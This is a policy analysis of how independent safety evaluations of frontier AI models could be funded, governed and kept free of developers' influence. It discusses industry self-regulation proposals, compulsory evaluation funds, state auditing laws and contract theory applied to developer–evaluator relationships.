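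Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, which no contracted auditor could do.

"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model four days before release would still comply. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger rule, but Hassabis did not write that. A full 30 days would be enough for all but the last tier of the British institute's methods. Even then, the science would not justify saying that a model had "passed." Nguyen and colleagues recommend that such a body certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring,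 and they say the body's early results deserve only provisional confidence.

Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the money so that the body could attract skilled staff and pay for computing power. His essay calls for a board that "includes" independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify. A board of eleven with only two professors would fit that wording. Axios, which interviewed him, reports that he envisaged an independent majority, with winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, serving alongside people from industry and government. With an independent majority, the developers' influence would depend mainly on whether they could stop paying.

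The proposal won unusually broad support. Kahn reports that Sam Altman called it thoughtful and that Satya Nadella endorsed it two months before warning that a handful of entities should not control oversight. David Sacks, who had generally opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei wanted to go further and favoured a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a release.

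Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who leads the safety nonprofit LawZero, understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but objected that the plan lacked a precise route to mandatory rules. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the body's standards. His objection is serious because someone has to decide when the tests have become effective and robust. If the developers controlled the board that made that decision, they could prolong the voluntary stage for as long as it suited them.

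### FINRA and its supervisor

Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and disciplines those that break the rules. The firms pay for it through fees based partly on their revenue, registered staff and trading. A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to be a member, so it cannot escape an unwelcome rule by resigning. This also makes FINRA's income far more secure than voluntary dues would be.

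FINRA's board has more public governors than industry representatives. Nguyen and colleagues report a lasting worry about "composition drift", in which public governors acquire new conflicts of interest and the board focuses less on the public. An AI body would face the same risk. A professor with no ties to any developer might join its board, accept a research grant from a developer two years later, and still count towards the independent majority.

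The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. Under the Securities Exchange Act, FINRA has to submit its rule changes to the SEC, and most need the agency's approval. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules, inspect the organisation, review its disciplinary decisions and, for good cause, remove its officers or directors. FINRA's member firms therefore cannot weaken its rules just by persuading its board. Critics still complain that FINRA is too lenient with the firms that fund it, but they can take those complaints to the SEC.

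Days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar AI body under the SEC, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the idea. Kahn attributes the choice of the SEC to its explicit legal authority to oversee self-regulatory organisations. He calls it the only federal agency with that authority, although the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a similar body for the futures industry. The SEC's authority covers securities markets, so Congress would probably have to extend it before the agency could supervise tests of AI models in the same way.

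### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The developers began planning a joint body without a supervisor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay of 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days after the essay, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September The Information reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

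Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had originally wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says they changed course because a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李, in the Chinese financial press report *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the federal plan. The White House told the three companies to find a consensus within the industry before the government became involved.

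Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists the functions that the companies had in mind:

- supporting outside organisations that test models before release;
- writing guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents;
- defining what developers' existing voluntary commitments require in practice;
- setting the qualifications for independent auditors of models and companies.

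Most of these details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information while the plan was still changing. OpenAI publicly confirmed only that the three companies were working on a standards body.

The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. Some members thought the US government's centre lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and wanted the authority to run additional evaluations. Much of the case for joint ownership depends on this decision. A body that only writes standards can still make rivals follow the same rules, including a minimum number of days for testing, but it doesn't employ a shared team of testers or keep the developers' secrets in one place. Each developer would still choose its own auditor and could drop one whose report it disliked.

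Contracted auditors might become more dependent on developers than they are now. They already need a developer's consent to see a model. If the authority decided who qualified as an auditor, they would also need the approval of a body that the same developers controlled. This could give developers much of the influence that the AI Evaluator Forum's signatories want to deny them. Publishing clear criteria and having someone outside the industry decide contested cases would reduce the danger.

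The reported candidates for leading roles would bring political influence. The working group considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, for chief executive. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. Some of the people under consideration had not yet been approached, so the names show only what kind of leader the companies wanted.

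Two possible scientific advisers show how hard it is to find experts with no ties to the companies. Both would bring rare expertise. Beth Barnes runs METR, which evaluates Anthropic and OpenAI and would presumably need to meet the authority's qualifications for auditors, so she would be advising on rules for her own organisation. Paul Christiano advises the US government's centre and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, so he would be advising on rules that apply to OpenAI.

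The plan gives the authority no known power to punish a member, and Stan notes that the companies have not said how it would enforce its standards. Because no law backs the authority, a developer could refuse to join, or leave after a bad result. The founders could relax a rule without asking any public body. Keeping failed models off the American market was the second stage of Hassabis's plan, and the authority could not do that either. Without a supervisor, it is also harder to answer concerns about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

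Contracts could replace some of these powers. The founders could commit to paying dues for five years, giving notice long before leaving, and letting the authority publish its findings about a member that resigned. They could also give an outside trustee a veto over changes that weaken the rules. Large customers and insurers might then insist on the authority's approval, so a developer that left would lose business. None of the reported plans includes such terms, and the three companies could still rewrite the agreement if they all agreed.

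Smaller competitors have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety and asked who would write the rules. The authority would set the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation, so its founders could influence which of their rivals have to undergo it. According to 李, Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round, though they could be included later if they built stronger models.

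Sacks made a related point against Amodei's proposals for legal rules in November. He argued, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of compliance but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. A jointly owned body could meet this objection better than separate contracts could if it exempted weaker models, charged dues in proportion to revenue and gave new members a real vote. A newcomer could then use tests that it could not have afforded to build. If the founders kept the votes and charged everyone the same fee, Gomez's accusation would be hard to answer.

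By early December 2026, no established outlet had confirmed a news aggregator's report that the authority had formally launched in October. The White House milestones of 3 December, as listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, gave the planned authority no role and left each company to hire its own auditor. Three days earlier, Amodei, who heads one of the three founding companies, had suggested that Congress require independent audits and embedded evaluators. He argued that only a legal mandate, which the current plan lacks, could ensure that every company complied.

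### The Frontier Model Forum and the 2023 consortium

The three companies already belong to a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It is an industry-funded nonprofit, separate from the AI Evaluator Forum. Its members write guidance on safety practices, exchange information about threats and weaknesses in their models, and support research, including through a fund of more than $10 million for independent researchers. The Frontier Model Forum does not approve models for release, license auditors or punish members.

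The Frontier Model Forum's record shows that competitors can share some sensitive information and pay for a common staff over several years. It gives much less evidence about whether they would accept an unwelcome verdict, since the Forum has no power to impose one. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating new institutions. The planned authority could answer this doubt by doing something the Forum does not, such as publishing a test result that delays a founding developer's release.

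In 2023, Gruetzemacher, Chan, Frazier and colleagues suggested in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* that developers and third-party evaluators join one organisation. They thought the field had too narrow a range of evaluators, spread its effort badly and gave people the wrong incentives. A consortium could divide the work, coordinate developers' responses when a test revealed a serious danger, and help manage responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable.

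The planned authority would set qualifications for evaluators, whereas evaluators in the consortium would help write the rules. They could insist on enough time and on the right to publish, and developers would have to argue with them openly instead of presenting terms to one small firm at a time. The evaluators' influence would depend on how many votes each side held, and members with such different interests might struggle to agree. Evaluators would still need the developers' models, so the membership rules would have to guarantee access.

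International membership would be another advantage. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an American body funded by industry set international standards. They suggest reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations while the founders are still writing the rules.

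## The case for taking payment and appointment out of the developers' hands

A contracted auditor usually depends on the developer for its next job, and a jointly owned body depends on several developers for its budget. Critics of both arrangements want someone else to control the money and the choice of evaluator. Developers would have to pay into a common fund, and a public authority or neutral administrator would assign an evaluator to each company, much as a health department assigns inspectors to restaurants.

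Some recent US laws and bills provide for independent verification organisations (IVOs), evaluators that a public authority has licensed or designated. But a licence alone does not change who pays. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the US government designated credit rating agencies and banks paid them. A bank that could not get the top rating from one agency could try another. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) fear that AI developers will shop for evaluators in the same way. They want developers to keep paying for evaluations but no longer choose who carries them out.

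### A compulsory fund, step by step

The plan begins with a law that obliges developers to pay. Each developer's fee would depend on how much work it was likely to create, based on factors such as how many families of models it had, how much they changed and how complex they were to assess. Developers would pay in advance, and the law would provide for collecting unpaid fees. Drug regulation is a precedent. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, but the agency decides whether a drug is safe enough to sell.

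Kalkar and colleagues propose dividing control between two bodies. A designation body would decide which evaluators qualify and check the quality of their work. A fund administrator, housed within the designation body but governed separately, would collect the fees, assign evaluators and pay them. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the administrator. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, and outside auditors would check its accounts every year.

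The administrator would divide the money into five accounts:

- the evaluations themselves;
- a protected reserve for repeating tests, investigating incidents and checking whether fixes had worked;
- grants for shared methods, training and new evaluators;
- public reporting of trends across many evaluations;
- administration, including security, appeals and financial audits.

When developers contract for their own evaluations, they have little reason to commission a second opinion just after an embarrassing incident. The administrator could use the reserve to pay for one when documented evidence of a risk justified it, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto the work.

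If a developer were preparing a model that might help someone design a virus, the administrator would invite bids from evaluators designated for biological risks. Each would submit a plan stating the question, the model version, the methods and the access it needed. A committee of fixed-term members would reject any bid with inadequate methods, security or staff before comparing prices. If several good bids remained, the committee could rotate the work among the bidders or hold a further competition. The developer could object that the winner had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not name a replacement.

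The evaluator would receive its fee in stages, for example after collecting the data, handing over the evidence and submitting the final assessment. To be paid, it would have to use certified staff and either follow its approved plan or explain any changes to it. It would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The administrator would not see the findings, so it could not reward or punish the evaluator for them.

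This process could be slow. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers release a new model about every two months, and they want evaluators to reassess a model whenever its developer updates it. If every release needed a separate round of bidding, the developer might replace a model before anyone had tested it. The administrator could avoid this by assigning an evaluator to a family of models for a year or two in advance, but it would then need rules for rotating evaluators.

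Developers could not refuse to pay into the fund, but they could still lobby legislators to lower the fees or weaken the administrator. Evaluators also have an interest in the plan. Kalkar and several colleagues work for evaluation organisations that might apply for the money, which is a reason to look closely at how much the plan would spend and on whom.

No one has yet built such a fund for AI, but researchers have tested central assignment and pooled payment for pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

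### A voluntary fund modelled on German inspectors

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a European scheme that would start without a law. The scheme is modelled on the TÜV, Germany's technical inspection associations. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, and such organisations now inspect products from cars to medical devices.

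Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading AI company pay perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into an assessment fund. They put this at about $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what a large American company pays for its financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing joint organisation, would provide the initial funding.

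The two plans would charge companies differently. A fee based on capital spending is easy to calculate and grows automatically with investment. But a company that built huge data centres and released one model a year would pay more than a smaller rival that released ten, even though the rival created more work for evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues' fee would match the amount of work more closely, but someone would have to estimate that amount, and developers would probably dispute the estimates.

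The more important difference is that contributions to Koivula and Tlaie's fund would be voluntary. A company that disliked its assessors could stop paying, much as it could leave a jointly owned body. The TÜV's history does not remove this worry, because the entrepreneurs who founded the first association were organising inspection for themselves.

A trust could make a voluntary fund more secure. Meta finances its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, through an irrevocable trust that initially received $130 million to cover six years. The board still needs Meta to add more before the money runs out. If AI developers paid several years' contributions into a similar trust, evaluators could publish unwelcome findings during that period without losing their funding.

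### When governments should do the testing

Public money or compulsory fees could also pay for government evaluators. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States, to work out when public bodies should audit companies themselves and when they should supervise private auditors.

They propose a rule with three steps. The first is to ask how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical when the risks are uncertain, a failure could seriously harm outsiders, the information is sensitive, and the company's claims are costly to verify. The more of these conditions apply, the stronger the case for a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints. In less critical cases, the second step is to ask who already has the staff, expertise and access to do the work efficiently, or could most easily acquire them. The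 third is to assign each part of the audit separately, because the best organisation to design a test may not be the best one to collect the evidence or judge it.

Public bodies play different roles in aviation and telecommunications audits. When an aircraft maker wants approval for a civil airliner, public bodies are heavily involved in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For devices that use radio frequencies, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and public bodies check the auditors.

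Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical evaluations of advanced AI models, especially those that need gray-box or white-box access. Private firms could run black-box tests and audit companies' governance and security, under public supervision. This division is open to question, because a governance audit relies on confidential records that outsiders cannot check. It may therefore need at least as much independence as a model evaluation, and supervisors would have to examine the evidence behind it, not just the auditor's qualifications.

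Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any of the nine regimes worked well. Governments may inspect aircraft closely because private inspection would be less safe, or because voters demanded it after accidents. The cases show how governments have divided the work, which is weaker evidence about how they should divide it for AI.

Governments would struggle to hire enough auditors. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the United States or the European Union might each need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. The field has a few hundred specialists, so one government could hire most of them and still have too few inspectors. The US centre's current budget of $10 million would pay for 40 people at $250,000 per employee and leave nothing for computing power.

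The British institute built its technical staff within a few years, so a government can hire experts if it pays for them. Stein and colleagues suggest combining public money with industry fees, concentrating public staff on the most critical audits, and training more people by having them carry out evaluations. In the meantime, a government without enough experts could pay private specialists and keep the power to appoint them.

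### An auditor of auditors

If private firms do much of the evaluation work, someone has to check them. In financial auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does this. Congress created it in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had overlooked signs of fraud while earning millions in consulting fees from Enron.

The PCAOB, a private nonprofit, registers the firms that audit public companies, sets auditing standards, inspects samples of the firms' work and can discipline them. The SEC supervises it, as it does FINRA, and approves its budget. The PCAOB is funded by compulsory fees on public companies and on brokers and dealers in securities, so a company that dislikes an inspection cannot cut the board's income.

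Those fees fund the PCAOB, but each public company still hires and pays its own auditor. The PCAOB is a good precedent for making an industry fund the supervision of its auditors, but not for having a fund assign them. Legislators could copy it and leave the market for AI evaluations otherwise unchanged. A developer would still choose its evaluator, but the evaluator would know that an inspector might later reopen its files. Studies of audit inspections offer some evidence of how much protection that would give.

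Kalkar and colleagues want a designation body that both assigns evaluators and inspects their work. It would review a random sample of evaluations, those with the greatest consequences, and any that drew credible complaints. It would accept an evaluation, accept it with corrections, or find it seriously deficient. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, the body would stop giving the evaluator new work and could withdraw its designation. The body would not run evaluations itself, because it would then be judging its own work.

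Inspectors of AI evaluators would often have no settled standard to apply, unlike accounting inspectors, who can compare an auditor's files with established standards. Kalkar and colleagues would begin with what an inspector can already check, such as the evaluators' expertise and record-keeping, and add requirements on methods as researchers showed which ones worked.

Every requirement also makes it harder for a new firm to enter the field. A consulting company with thousands of staff can employ people to handle applications and inspections, but an evaluator with ten staff may have to take people off testing to do this. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want requirements that match a firm's size, grants for newcomers and designations limited to particular kinds of work. A biology specialist could then qualify without showing that it could test a model's hacking ability. A larger organisation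 could also lead an evaluation and bring in small firms as subcontractors. These measures would help only if the committee awarding the work gave newcomers a fair chance.

### Five questions for a new body

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, listed five problems that an American AI body would have to solve: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. They had in mind a body like FINRA, but a compulsory fund would face the same problems.

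Nguyen and colleagues are stricter about independence than Kalkar and colleagues, since they would keep industry money out of safety standards altogether. The compulsory fund would spend developers' fees on shared methods, which could shape those standards. But a company gains much less influence from a fee it must pay than from a donation it can withdraw. If the companies had no vote on how the money was spent, banning industry money completely might exclude useful funding for little gain.

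National security is a harder problem, because an evaluation might show how to carry out an attack. If the body worked too closely with intelligence agencies, it could become one of them in practice, without the usual protections for such work. If it had too little contact with them, some of the most dangerous capabilities might go untested, and the United States could first learn of them from an adversary. Under the fund plan, the developer and the designation body would receive the full report, while the public would get a statement of the scope, the overall result and the limitations. This would protect sensitive details but require the public to trust officials to describe the result fairly.

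The US centre's halt in publishing, and its staff's reported contacts with the White House, give reason for caution. Kalkar and colleagues think it may be wise to protect the designation body from political changes, budget restrictions and government salary caps. It could sit outside government, like ABET, the nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees. Someone would still have to appoint its board, but fixed terms and appointments by several institutions would make it harder for one administration to replace everyone at once.

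Legitimacy depends partly on what the body tests. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that people would trust a body that studied only the dangers that worried companies and security agencies, and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to examine how AI works in schools and workplaces. But a broader scope would worsen the shortage of experts unless the fund also trained more of them, because an evaluator who studies a tutoring program has less time for dangerous models.

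Funding an evaluator does not guarantee it access, because developers can still refuse. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator list the information it needs and that the designation body check that the request is proportionate. The law would require developers to share the information. An evaluator that did not get enough could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a developer could not obtain a clean result by withholding documents.

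Models would still be hard to measure no matter who paid the evaluators. Models soon score near the top of many benchmarks, and reports often omit the uncertainty in their results. A neutral fund could pay for better methods, but for now its evaluators would have to use the same imperfect tests as everyone else.

### What the laws require

The laws that US states passed in 2026 mainly regulate who may act as an evaluator or require developers to hire one, which is much less than advocates of pooled funding want.

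California's SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to use one. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit that followed the identified standards, but the audit does not decide the case. Under an earlier draft, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

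From 1 January 2029, AB 1405, a companion law, bars anyone from selling or conducting an audit of an AI system's compliance with California law without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may accept reasonable pay from the company they audit, but they may not audit their own work. They must also turn down an audit if a business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Accenture might therefore be unable to audit Anthropic's compliance while the two companies sell services together.

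AB 1405 also shows how licensing can favour established firms. Licensed accountants count as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, so large accounting firms can rely on systems they already have. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the state may charge registration fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme, which officials put at $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version. If 50 auditors shared the lower figure equally, each would owe $100,000 a year. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce called a registry premature because no objective standards yet existed for judging auditors, and warned that inconsistent audits would breed distrust.

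*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois was the first state to make independent audits of frontier developers compulsory. SB 315 requires annual audits from 1 January 2028 for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, says the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its own published safety framework. If so, the developer writes the rules and also chooses who checks its compliance with them. Carahsoft adds that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and that a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days.

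Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the higher penalty is less than 0.6% of the annual revenue of any developer the audit duty covers, so publishing the reports may put more pressure on a large company than the penalty does.

Connecticut's HB 5222 created a voluntary pilot in May 2026. Kalkar and colleagues report that the state may approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. A company that passes can use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit. Connecticut controls both the standards and the list of evaluators, which is more than California does. But with at most five places, the choice of the first evaluators could shape the market for years.

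The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go furthest. It would require very large frontier developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed through the Commerce Department, to verify that they were containing catastrophic risks.

| Law or bill | Is an evaluation mandatory? | Who selects the evaluator? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
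| California SB 813 | No | The company, if it wants an evaluation; the state designates IVOs | The assessed company may pay |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Normally the audited company | The audited company may pay |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | The developer hires the auditor; detailed fee rules not reported |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No | The state approves up to five; who chooses among them is not reported | Not reported |
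| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Yes, every six months | The Commerce Department licenses IVOs; who chooses among them is not reported | Not reported |

Federal licensing would apply one set of rules across the country, but it would also give an administration power over every licensed evaluator. An administration that wanted a favoured company to release a model quickly could delay a strict evaluator's licence or threaten not to renew it. Published criteria, written reasons for decisions and a right of appeal to a court would make this harder. A separate federal draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That would reduce the threat of lawsuits from developers, but it would not help an evaluator that had lost its licence.

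## Who should hold control where the contract is silent

Laws can settle who pays an evaluator, and contracts can settle what it may see, but neither can cover every situation. Suppose an agreement gives an evaluator 20 days with a model but does not say what happens if the model is replaced. On the tenth day, the developer replaces it with a much more capable version. The developer wants a report on the old version, and the evaluator wants to start again. Economists have studied for decades who should decide in such cases.

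Real agreements nearly always have gaps of this kind. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the reasons. People cannot foresee every situation, and drafting clauses for the ones they do foresee takes time and money. A court may be unable to verify what happened. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later or because one of them would give away a secret by raising the subject. The paper is about AI systems, whose instructions have similar gaps, and it draws on economists who wrote about firms in general. Applying the theory to AI evaluators is therefore an inference, and some parts carry over better than others.

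### Why contracts between separate organisations go wrong

In 1937 Ronald Coase proposed that people organise work inside a firm when this costs less than using the market. Oliver Williamson later attributed the cost of using the market to investments that lose much of their value outside one relationship, uncertainty about the future, and how often the parties deal with each other.

An evaluator might spend six months writing software that works only with one developer's internal systems. It could choose among several developers before it started, but now it has only one possible customer, which can demand a lower fee or a gentler report. Economists call this hold-up. A developer can suffer it too, because once it has vetted an evaluator's staff and built secure systems for them, it cannot easily switch evaluators a week before a launch. Uncertainty makes hold-up worse by leaving more gaps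 in the contract to exploit. When the parties deal with each other often, a special organisation is worth its cost because they can spread that cost over many transactions.

Where these conditions hold, Williamson expected the parties to replace arm's-length contracts with shared governance or, in the extreme, a merger. Robertson (2006), in *Transaction Costs, Trust, and the Structuring of Markets*, points out that merger is only the best-known option, since market economies contain many kinds of institution for buying and selling. Frontier evaluation seems to meet Williamson's conditions. Much of the work is specific to one developer, and new models are released rapidly, which brings uncertainty and frequent dealings. By this reasoning, embedding the same evaluators for years or setting up a joint body should work better than hiring a new firm for each launch.

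Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, thought this reasoning explained why separate firms quarrel but not why a merger should end the quarrel, since a supplier's owner does not become selfless on becoming the buyer's employee. They also noticed that if merging always lowered costs, a buyer could acquire its supplier, keep the old price as an internal charge, pay the manager the subsidiary's whole profit, and never be worse off. Firms would then have no reason to stop growing, so a useful theory had to explain what a merger makes worse.

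### Ownership as the right to fill the gaps

Grossman and Hart divided contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. In their example, a publisher orders a certain number of copies from a printer and then learns that more would sell. If the contract has no clause on a second print run, the owner of the press holds the residual right to decide whether to do one. One side can gain that right only if the other loses it, and that loss is the drawback of a merger.

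The loss matters because it affects how much each side invests beforehand. In Grossman and Hart's model, the two sides sign a contract and then invest in the relationship in ways that no contract can specify. When a gap in the contract later appears, they bargain over it. Because both know the facts and bargaining costs nothing, they always agree on the best course, whoever owns the press. But each gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds. The owner usually has the better fallback, so it gets more. The other side foresees this and invests less, even though neither side ever walks away.

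If the decisions a contract leaves open hardly affect one side, the other side should make them. If they matter to both sides, every way of assigning control distorts at least one side's investment, and the best choice is the one that does the least damage.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, narrowed ownership to a single right, the right to exclude others from an asset. In their example, a chef on a yacht can learn, at a cost of 100, a cuisine that is worth 240 to one customer, a tycoon, and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will need the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon, so he expects a third of the 240, or 80, and does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef has to bargain only with the tycoon, because skippers are easy to replace. The chef then expects half, or 120, and learns the cuisine.

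For AI evaluators, the developer's model corresponds to the yacht. Unless a contract or a law provides otherwise, the developer can exclude any evaluator from it, even one with its own board, staff and money. If this comparison is right, an access clause or a legal duty to grant access matters as much as who owns the evaluator, because it limits the developer's right to exclude.

Grossman and Hart generally assume that a company can audit an independent supplier as thoroughly as its own subsidiary, so it learns nothing new by merging with the supplier. But they concede in a footnote that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right, which only an owner holds. This exception may be common in frontier AI, because nobody can list in advance every record that will matter after an incident, and a developer can refuse to hand over any record the contract doesn't list.

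Hart and Moore's account of dismissal is the most direct argument about owning an evaluator. The owner of a firm can dismiss one worker and keep the colleagues and equipment, while a dissatisfied customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. Workers therefore tend to act partly in the interest of whoever controls the assets they need. Hart and Moore treat this as an advantage of ownership because the owner gets better service, but it would be a danger in a safety evaluator. Developers that controlled a joint body could agree to remove an analyst who had written a damaging report, whereas a developer that had hired an outside firm would have to give up the entire team.

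Hart and Moore also separate control from profit. A company can buy a share of another's profit by contract, and needs ownership only if it wants to make the other's decisions. The theory can therefore apply to nonprofit evaluators too.

### An evaluator chooses how much to invest

An invented example shows how control affects effort. An evaluator chooses how much effort, *e*, to put into tools for testing one developer's systems. The tools create value of 12*e* for the two organisations together. The effort costs the evaluator *e*², so each additional unit costs more than the last. The total surplus is 12*e* − *e*², which is greatest when *e* is 6. The tools are then worth 72 and the effort costs 36, which leaves a surplus of 36. If a court could measure effort, the parties would write 6 into the contract, but the example assumes that it can't.

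In the first case, the developer can withdraw access after the evaluator has built the tools. The tools are useless without access, so the evaluator has no fallback and expects to receive half of their value, or 6*e*. It maximises 6*e* − *e*² by choosing an effort of 3, and the surplus falls to 27.

If the evaluator controls the tools and another client would pay 8*e* for them, the evaluator's fallback is 8*e*. A deal with the original developer adds 4*e*, of which the evaluator gets half, so it expects a total of 10*e* and chooses an effort of 5. The surplus is 35, nearly the maximum. The evaluator stays with the original developer because the tools are worth more there.

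Finally, each side might have a veto over any use of the tools, including a sale to someone else, so neither has a fallback. The evaluator again expects 6*e* and chooses *e* = 3.

| Who controls the tools | What the evaluator expects | Effort | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs to, because a court can enforce effort | Whatever the contract fixes | 6 | 36 |
| The developer, which can withdraw access | 6*e* | 3 | 27 |
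| The evaluator, which could earn 8*e* elsewhere | 10*e* | 5 | 35 |
| Both, each with a veto | 6*e* | 3 | 27 |

The developer would need to be paid to give up control of the tools. When it holds them, it gets 18 and the evaluator gets 9, after subtracting the cost of effort. When the evaluator holds them, the developer gets 10 and the evaluator gets 25. The evaluator could pay the developer between 8 and 16 at the outset and leave both better off. Hart and Moore assume that people always have enough money for such payments. A small nonprofit evaluator may not, and an inefficient arrangement could then persist.

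The result also depends on how much the other client would pay. If that client would pay only 4*e*, the evaluator would choose an effort of 4 and the surplus would be 32. If nobody else could use the tools, the evaluator would choose 3, as if the developer controlled them. Hart and Moore similarly conclude that if an asset is useless without a particular person, that person may as well own it, even if somebody else does the investing. Owning its tools therefore protects an evaluator only to the extent that it can use them for other clients. Common technical standards, which would let the same tests run on several developers' systems, might do more for evaluators than a clause giving them ownership of the software.

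The developer may also have to invest, for example in a secure system through which outsiders can examine its models. If it could offer that system to other evaluators, it too would invest more when it controlled the system. Each side should then own its own work, which is roughly the arrangement between a developer and a contracted auditor.

### Vetoes

Hart and Moore conclude that no more than one party should hold a veto over an asset. In the example, a veto for the developer takes away the evaluator's chance to sell elsewhere and gives the developer no new opportunity, so the evaluator invests less and the developer invests no more than before.

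Their objection applies to a joint body in which every founder must agree, but not necessarily to one that decides by majority. Hart and Moore recommend a majority vote when an asset becomes productive only if more than half of some key group take part. A safety standard may be such an asset. If it has little value until most frontier developers adopt it, giving control to a majority of them would make sense, at least from the developers' point of view.

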